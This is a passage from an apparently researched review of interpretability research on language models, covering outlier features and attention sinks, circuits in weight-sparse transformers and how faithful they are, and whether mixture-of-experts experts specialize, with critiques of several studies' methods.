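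To do this perfectly, a head would have to give every other token a weight of exactly zero, which softmax cannot produce. With two tokens, cutting one token's weight to 0.001 requires a gap of 6.9 between their scores, and cutting it to a millionth requires 13.8. Training can therefore keep widening the gap without the weight ever reaching zero. Normalization shrinks large values before they reach the head, so the previous layer has to produce even larger ones.

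If this is right, a head with an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. One of their modifications, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly 0. The other modification, gated attention, multiplies the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off. The table shows perplexity for BERT and a small version of Meta's OPT. Their scores are not comparable because the two models do different prediction tasks.

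| Model | Attention | Before rounding | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gated | 15.55 | 16.02 |

The results with the gate support the explanation in both models. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the gate reduced 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the unrounded model's 12. Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not say why. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, later revised the method so that it also worked for models that, like OPT, predict the next token.

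Training choices still affect outliers in a model with gates. When He and colleagues trained the gated OPT model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units, its kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8 and rounding did more damage. Heads that do nothing are probably one reason for outliers, but the optimizer can still produce outliers when a gate gives the heads another way to do nothing.

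Gates have since reached commercial-scale models, this time because they improve performance and make training more stable. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 30 variants, using models with up to 15 billion parameters and a dataset of 3.5 trillion tokens. A gate on each head's output had both benefits and also reduced the outliers. The Qwen3-Next models use this design.

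### Attention sinks

In models that predict the next token, the first token often has the same role as the separator in BERT. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Such tokens often carry extreme values, known as massive activations. These overlap with the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues, but an explanation of one may not fully cover the other, because massive activations occur at only a few tokens, while outlier features affected about three quarters of the positions in large models.

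If heads needed massive activations to create a sink, removing the activations should remove the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) by training 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
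|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sinks survived with much smaller activations, and the models worked slightly better. So the 2023 account describes one way a sink can form, but a sink does not require massive activations. The timing also varies between models. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer as the sink in Llama.

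Researchers also disagree about what sinks are for. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks steer some heads towards nearby words. McClendon and colleagues describe two other proposals. The first is that sinks stop the representations of different tokens from blending together, and the second is that large activations weaken the gradients that collect at the sink during training. Their measurements support part of the second. The gradient shrank in proportion to the overall size of the token's activations, but the largest coordinate had no special role.

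Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* by training 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without softmax attention. The models without it were recurrent, meaning that they update a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 92% to 98% in the softmax models, by 45% to 57% in recurrent models whose memory gradually fades, and by 68% to 111% in recurrent models without fading. Being recurrent was therefore not enough to prevent the damage.

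The softmax models also depended heavily on their largest coordinate. Hiding it from the part of the attention layer that computes scores raised perplexity by 1,691% in one softmax model, but by only 2% in a recurrent model with fading. Yet replacing the coordinate with its average value throughout the layer raised the softmax model's perplexity by only 8%. The coordinate seems to act as a constant that helps set the scores, which fits the theory that outliers help heads control where attention goes. Nazari and colleagues suggest that fading gives a model another way to focus on some tokens, but leave this for others to test. When they applied rotations like QuaRot's, most of the difference between the models disappeared, and perplexity rose by between 9% and 13% in every model.

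### What safety research gained

Engineers and interpretability researchers found the same large values in many models, and each field's experiments helped explain the other's. There is now good evidence that both Adam and normalization help align these values with coordinates. The evidence partly supports the idea that some attention heads do nothing.

The benefit to safety is indirect, since these results don't show whether a model will behave safely. Knowing that some coordinates reflect the optimizer can stop a researcher from mistaking them for important concepts, and it affects which units are worth trying to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites the Anthropic study for the claim that there is little reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to align with single coordinates. That claim is the study's theoretical starting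 point, but its main finding was that trained models do favour some coordinates.

Removing outliers might help a model keep its refusals after compression, because rounding errors would be smaller. But the compression studies measure success by perplexity and benchmark scores, not refusals. Kadadekar also recorded some of the biggest losses of refusals in AWQ models, even though AWQ already accounts for large activations.

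## Weight sparsity as a route to readable circuits

Engineers prune a network to make it smaller or faster. Interpretability researchers have also tried reducing the number of connections, because a network with fewer of them might be easier to understand. In one attempt, researchers at OpenAI gradually forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. The resulting models contain small circuits that a person can follow, but they need far more compute to train and run than ordinary models.

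### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights from some trained networks without lowering their accuracy. Training the small network from the start would save even more computation, but engineers found that sparse networks trained this way learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued that the weights' starting values caused this. They hypothesized that a large network with random starting values contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone for no more steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket because its weights happened to start at useful values.

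To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their starting values and repeated the process. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets stayed as accurate as the full network until only about 3% of the weights were left. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to fall with 21% of the weights left.

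Finding tickets did not reduce the compute needed for training, since getting down to 21% of the weights takes about seven rounds of training and pruning (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). But the result raised a question for interpretability. If a small part of a network can do the whole task, the other weights might only be hiding a simple mechanism.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning ResNet-50, an image classifier, makes it easier to interpret by removing clutter, makes it harder to interpret by forcing it to pack concepts together, or makes no difference. To measure interpretability, they compared the areas of an image where a unit responds most strongly with areas that people had labelled with a concept, such as a colour or an object. A unit counts as interpretable if the shared area is more than 5% of the total area the two cover. This is a low bar,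 since two 100-pixel areas need to share only 10 pixels (10/190 ≈ 0.053).

Pruning did not increase the number of interpretable units, which held steady until about 17% of the weights were left, then fell gradually, as accuracy did. By this measure, the weights that the network did not need for accuracy had not made it harder to interpret. Frankle and Bau tested only one type of network, and they removed individual weights while keeping every unit, so they left open whether deleting whole units would have a different effect.

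### Forcing weights to zero during training

Gao and colleagues impose sparsity during training instead of afterwards, so the model has to learn with few connections. They present this as safety research because understanding a model's mechanisms could improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour.

The researchers train models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Python code. After each update by a version of the Adam optimizer, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls gradually to the target, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimizer still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes it large enough. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many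 neurons.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must work out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they prune the model to the smallest circuit that can still do it. The circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node i gets a mask number τ_i, and its activation x_i becomes

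x_i × H(τ_i) + m_i × (1 − H(τ_i))

H(τ_i) is 1 if τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise, and m_i is the node's average activation over the training text. A node therefore works normally if its mask is positive and is otherwise fixed at its average. The search adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes in the circuit low. Because H jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute, as attacks on quantized image networks do. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

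The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. When the researchers disabled only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but also made it less capable. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model more capable.

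### How a model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. The "quote detector" is positive for both single and double marks, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

An attention head in a later layer uses both signals. Attention heads score each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. In this head, the query is always positive and the key comes from the quote detector, so the opening mark gets the highest score however far back it is. The head then copies that token's value, which comes from the type classifier. The model writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

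This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that the two neurons and the head's two channels have. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others respond to other things too.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. For example, if each opening bracket counts as 1, then after 10 tokens a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, which is below the threshold.

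The whole model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, and the model closed a flat list twice. These tests are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the mistakes were predicted from the circuit and then observed in the whole model.

Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. The bracket circuit's main channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher who did not already know the task would struggle to find the circuit.

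### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues borrowed sparsity from efficiency research, where it was attractive because it saved compute. Their weight-sparse models instead need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. As with unstructured pruning, ordinary chips gain little speed from the scattered zeros. Training still calculates a gradient for every weight and leaves many neurons that never activate.

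"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" calls it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models with most weights set to zero. The OpenAI team hopes to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, the company's leading model in 2020, but had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

One proposal for studying existing dense models is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Training penalizes translation errors. It also switches from one model to the other partway through a calculation and penalizes any resulting change in the dense model's predictions. If the two models compute in the same way, a researcher can find a mechanism in the sparse one and test it in the dense one.

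In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to indicate a single quotation mark when the text contained a double one. Translating this change through the bridge made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model on one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

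Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of the cost by borrowing a second compression method. Double sparse factorization approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. Engineers use it to shrink models. Yan and colleagues use it because each of the units between A and B has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes it a possible building block for circuits. They choose A and B to minimize the average of

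‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h recorded from ordinary text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. The original model needs no retraining when they replace only one matrix.

At equal loss, this method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to train their replacements, and it usually produced circuits with fewer edges. It worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small also worked after the researchers retrained the nonzero values. The circuits still describe an approximation of the original model, so users have to check that the approximation behaves like the original.

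### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit that performs a task may do it differently from the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for such differences in small models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model had to follow "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" and the same words about Mia with "she". In the second, it had to choose between "him" and "her" later in a sentence with two names, and in the third, it had to decide whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

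The main OpenAI result mostly held. On both pronoun tasks, circuits in the sparse models were smaller than those in the dense model. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

Drori then changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to contain a mechanism for this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. That is larger than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the ordinary task, as it should be, but still small enough that it could be mistaken for a real mechanism.

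Pruning can find such circuits because choosing which nodes to keep is a powerful form of training. There are about 10^57 ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000. Some of the resulting circuits will do things the full model never does, and pruning searches for whichever one scores best.

Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In one circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over every token. The circuit worked only because the remaining channels barely responded to anything except names.

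The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could choose the right pronoun in these by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had found the wrong rule.

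Layer normalization may be partly responsible. When pruning removes most of a token's activations, normalization enlarges the rest, so a few nodes can have as much influence as many nodes had before. Keeping the full model's scaling made the circuits much larger. On the same-gender sentences, this change made circuits from one model more faithful and circuits from a smaller model less faithful.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The criticism of the algorithm may not fully apply to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledged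 that using averages was still an imperfect test of faithfulness.

One researcher who replied to Drori had usually found that averages gave the smaller circuits. Another had seen the same problem with a different method and proposed a stricter test. An adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to disable, rather than disabling them all. A circuit that works only because particular nodes are missing should fail this test. The adversary must disable the same nodes for a whole batch of examples, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

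A third reply asked whether Drori had simply rediscovered the lottery ticket hypothesis. Drori answered that winning tickets are trained after pruning, whereas the earlier work behind the post had found masks that performed well on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a mask is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

Other interpretability methods have similar problems. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that several common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as Drori did with the nonsense task.

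### Pruning a finished model

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, so it would help if ordinary pruning also produced simpler circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether it does in vision transformers that classify images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights with Wanda, the method Hasan and colleagues had applied to chat models, then retrained the models to recover accuracy. For each of 100 types of image, Zhang extracted the circuit that decides whether an image belongs to that type.

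Zhang's extraction method avoids some of the problems Drori found. Circuits must reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and cannot benefit from normalization enlarging the remaining activations. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them until they matched their models equally well.

Circuits in the pruned models had about 3 times fewer weights than those in the original model at 70% pruning, and about 9 times fewer at 90%. Removing weights evenly from the whole model would reduce the count by factors of about 3.3 and 10, so the circuits shrank no more than the models did. They also included a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% in the original model. Circuits for different types of image overlapped at least as much as before pruning.

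Zhang checked that the circuits mattered by pruning 70% of the model's weights without retraining. The model's accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the weights inside the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 types, restoring a type's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the log probability of the right answer, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

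This casts some doubt on OpenAI's 16-fold figure, which also counts connections, because any circuit in a model with few weights will tend to have few connections. But Drori counted nodes, and sparse training still gave smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights can organize its computation around them, whereas pruning only removes weights from an already organized computation. Nobody has tested this explanation on vision transformers by training them with sparse weights under the same conditions.

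### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) explain single weights, which avoids the problem of finding a faithful circuit. They set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

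To test a rule, they restore the weight only in the places where the rule says it matters, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

L_0 is the loss of the normal model, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. Recovery is the fraction of the increase from L_0 to L_off that the rule removes. If turning the weight off raises the loss by 0.0010 and the rule reduces this increase to 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere except where the rule applies should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the increase and its opposite recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applied would pass.

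The table shows the share of nonzero weights that have a passing rule. In the strictest test, a rule passes only if the average score over ten new pieces of text is reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

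Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of explainable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%, and this result does not depend on the pruning algorithm that Drori criticized. But most nonzero weights, even in OpenAI's model, still had no reliable rule for when they matter. Such a rule also does not explain what a weight does in those cases or how it works with other weights.

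### Readable neurons in ordinary models

Gao and colleagues thought sparse training was worthwhile partly because most neurons in dense models seemed to have many unrelated functions. More recent studies suggest that this view of dense models was too pessimistic. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 neurons in an ordinary language model was enough to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. Their method doesn't require training the model further or training a sparse autoencoder.

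Cammarata attributes some of the field's early evidence to a badly designed network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Researchers had developed those improvements to help deep networks learn, so in this case the same changes improved performance and made the neurons easier to interpret.

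Cammarata also thinks that many apparently unrelated functions have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Counting a neuron's functions therefore depends on judgement. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main function, but this figure changes with how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines a function.

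Predictions are a better test than counts. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of neurons and asked whether each neuron would activate in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.

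The researcher who proposed the adversarial test suspected that Drori's criticism might also apply to the recent studies of neuron circuits, but had not checked. Setting thousands of neurons to zero can leave a combination that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The risk is probably lower when researchers rank neurons by their estimated effect, as Arora and colleagues do, than when they search directly for the subset with the lowest loss.

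Even if neurons in dense models are readable, the connections between them may not be. A typical neuron has thousands of connections, and in the two dense models only 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights passed the strictest test. Shone and Dunlap found that changing what a model recalls about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Sparse training may therefore still have an advantage for researchers who want a complete mechanism instead of a list of what each neuron does.

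For some safety work, such a list may be enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons from ordinary models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

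Unfamiliar situations are a harder problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's claims with an original aim of the field, to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears in use. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not cover the unusual inputs that matter most for that aim, just as many of Drori's circuits failed when both people in the sentence had the same gender.

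## Whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model can be interpreted

Engineers adopted mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to save computation, since only a few experts run for each token. Mistral AI's Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and it matches or beats the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on almost all common benchmarks. Interpretability researchers hoped that, because each expert runs on only some of the text, it might have a function that a person can describe. An auditor could then read a list of these functions and study the few relevant experts, instead of searching through millions of neurons.

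### What the first studies found

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested whether the experts in their model specialised by subject. They gave it text from the Pile, a collection of documents labelled by source, and counted which of a layer's eight experts received each token. ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in almost the same proportions. Only a set of synthetic maths problems differed, and only slightly. Routing depended more on the text's form than on its subject. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts.

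*OLMoE* (2024) reports more specialization than in Mixtral, in an open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which run on each token. If routing didn't depend on subject, each expert would receive 12.5% (8/64) of the tokens on any subject. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from ArXiv papers. In a middle layer, one expert specialized in religious words and another in geographical names. Tokens from general web pages were spread much more evenly across experts. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts may differ less because Mistral AI built them from a dense model, so they all started out the same.

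These percentages give the share of a subject's tokens that reach an expert, not the share of the expert's tokens that come from that subject. An expert could receive every ArXiv token and still process mostly other text.

### Less overlap in toy models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect experts to be interpretable. It extends Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments on superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts. The networks had to compress 100 artificial concepts into 20 dimensions and then recover them. A dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while MoE networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Concepts that go to different experts can't interfere with each other, and the networks with more experts stored fewer concepts per dimension.

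Chaudhari and colleagues call mixture-of-experts networks more "monosemantic", by which they mean only that concepts overlap less. A concept could still be spread over several neurons. The dense network also recovered the concepts more accurately at every level of rarity they tested, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Later work cites the result as evidence that sparser routing reduces superposition. But in this comparison, the MoE networks ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the active share stayed between 20% and 25%. The number of experts changed far more than the routing sparsity. The measure of concepts per dimension raises another doubt:

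(1/k) × Σ p_e × ‖W^e‖² / m

Here W^e is the weight matrix of expert e, m is its number of dimensions and k is the number of experts that run. The paper describes p_e both as the probability that expert e runs and as the average weight the router gives it. If p_e is the average weight, its values add up to 1 across the experts. Dividing by k would then halve the 10-expert network's score and cut the 20-expert network's score to a fifth, regardless of what their experts had learned.

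### Testing single neurons in real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six MoE language models with six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, subscripts in the typesetting language LaTeX, and loops in computer code. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that decides from a model's activations whether a token is an example of the concept. The probe could use only k neurons, with k between 1 and 64. They picked the neurons with the largest values of

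|average of h_j on examples − average of h_j on other tokens|

where h_j is the activation of neuron j. If a probe works well with one neuron, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept by itself.

Each probe's score is its F1, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged tokens that are examples of the concept and R is the share of examples that the probe flags. In the MoE models, one neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score. The dense models usually needed more neurons, and even then they represented some concepts poorly.

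Size does not explain the difference. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has a similar total number of parameters and uses about seven times as many per token. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic, and that future models may be "inherently transparent by design". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 already has far sparser routing than any model they tested.

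### How the test may favour MoE models

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of a dense model with the best single expert of an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an average Qwen expert would receive about 312, with 78 reserved for the final test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

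The best score from many small tests tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose that every probe were right 85% of the time, that the results were independent and that the researchers chose the best probe by its test score. The best of 6,144 experts would then typically score about 97%, and the best of 36 dense layers about 87%. Real experts are neither equally good nor independent, so the actual bias could be much smaller. But it would grow with routing sparsity, because sparser models usually have more experts with fewer tokens each. It could therefore produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparsity. Mixtral is also a questionable end point for that trend, because its experts probably began as copies from a dense model.

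Filtering by expert could also raise the scores by unbalancing the data. The 5,000 tokens contained equal numbers of examples and non-examples, but the tokens that reach a given expert may not. If 95% of them are closing brackets, a probe that always answers "closing bracket" gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. On balanced data, the same probe would score 0.67. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after filtering, some of the improvement comes from how the router sorts tokens rather than from the neurons.

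The probes also don't directly measure whether neurons are polysemantic, because they test whether a concept has its own neuron, not whether a neuron has only one concept. A dense model might have separate neurons for verbs of motion, speech and thought. Each would be easy to interpret, but none could identify all verbs, so the model would fail a test for a single verb neuron. This might explain why dense models did so badly here, despite Cammarata's evidence that most of their neurons are readable.

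A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same tokens and count an expert's neurons as inactive whenever the expert doesn't run. This would also be closer to what someone monitoring a model needs, because if a concept is spread over five experts, a neuron that detects it perfectly within one expert will still miss most of the concept's occurrences. Such a test may still show a difference between MoE and dense models, but the published size of that difference is not reliable.

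### Whether one sentence can describe an expert

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each expert, they collected the passages where it added most to the model's internal state and had a language model summarize them in one sentence. A second language model used that sentence to try to separate 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. For most of the hundreds of experts tested, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues patent documents, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts as narrow "task experts", rather than specialists in a broad subject or in individual words.

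One study divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's preferred words differed from its layer's average. In the late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. Part of this increase is automatic, because splitting groups can reveal differences but can't remove any. For example, if an expert promotes words about animals as often as its layer does, but all of them are about bees, the difference appears only when bees have their own group. Even an expert with a broad subject would therefore tend to score higher with more groups. Still, the size of the increase suggests that many experts in the late layers favour narrow sets of words.

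They also wrote prompts meant to activate 30 of OLMoE's experts. The useful finding is that these prompts consistently activated the experts they were written for. In most cases, the chosen expert was also among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, but only eight experts run for each token in a layer, so almost any expert that ran would qualify. On prompts written for other experts, the chosen expert did not run in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random.

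One failed description characterized an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages. The expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "Answers" and "jungle". The description matched no wrong passages, but it missed 70% of the right ones.

### Why similar inputs reach the same experts

Wang and colleagues, who treat the specialization of experts as an open problem, begin with the router's arithmetic. Let h be a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it at that layer, and P the matrix that turns it into expert scores. For two tokens i and j,

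‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h_i − h_j‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If ‖P‖ is 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, the scores can be at most 0.2 apart. The two tokens will therefore get mostly the same experts, except where experts are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version, which concentrates on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models.

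Their abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar routing, but the inequality shows only that they are sufficient. The router reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen scores, so two very different hidden states can produce the same scores. Wang and colleagues found many such pairs in several models.

According to this account, experts specialize because of how the model arranges its hidden states, not because the router sorts text by subject. When the word "apple" appeared in an everyday sentence and in computer code, gpt-oss-20b used many of the same experts for both in its first layer. The two uses shared fewer experts in later layers, where the hidden state depends more on context.

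The requirement to spread work evenly across experts can also determine which similarities between tokens the router responds to. If all tokens share some component μ, and P gives μ a higher score for one expert, that expert will receive too many tokens. A balanced router must therefore give μ about the same score for every expert, so μ has little effect on routing. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but not in a model whose developers balanced the work without adding a penalty to the training loss.

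### The same question, different experts

If each expert had a clear function, two solutions to the same maths problem should use similar sets of experts. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts in a layer that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. If each set has 20 experts and they share 15, the overlap is 15/25, or 60%.

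Routing overlapped by about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for the same model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher when the same model solved the same problem repeatedly. Which model wrote the solution therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did.

This is evidence against inferring an expert's function from the question, but it is weaker evidence on whether experts specialise in broad subjects, because every text in the test was competition maths. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret by itself, because two random sets would overlap by about that much if each contained three quarters of a layer's experts. The comparison between the groups is more informative.

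Inspecting a model's experts only while it reads a prompt could miss the ones it uses to answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began to answer, the routing diverged and removing the other 20 experts mattered much more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed format of the model's replies is partly responsible, and removing the chat formatting reduced the effect.

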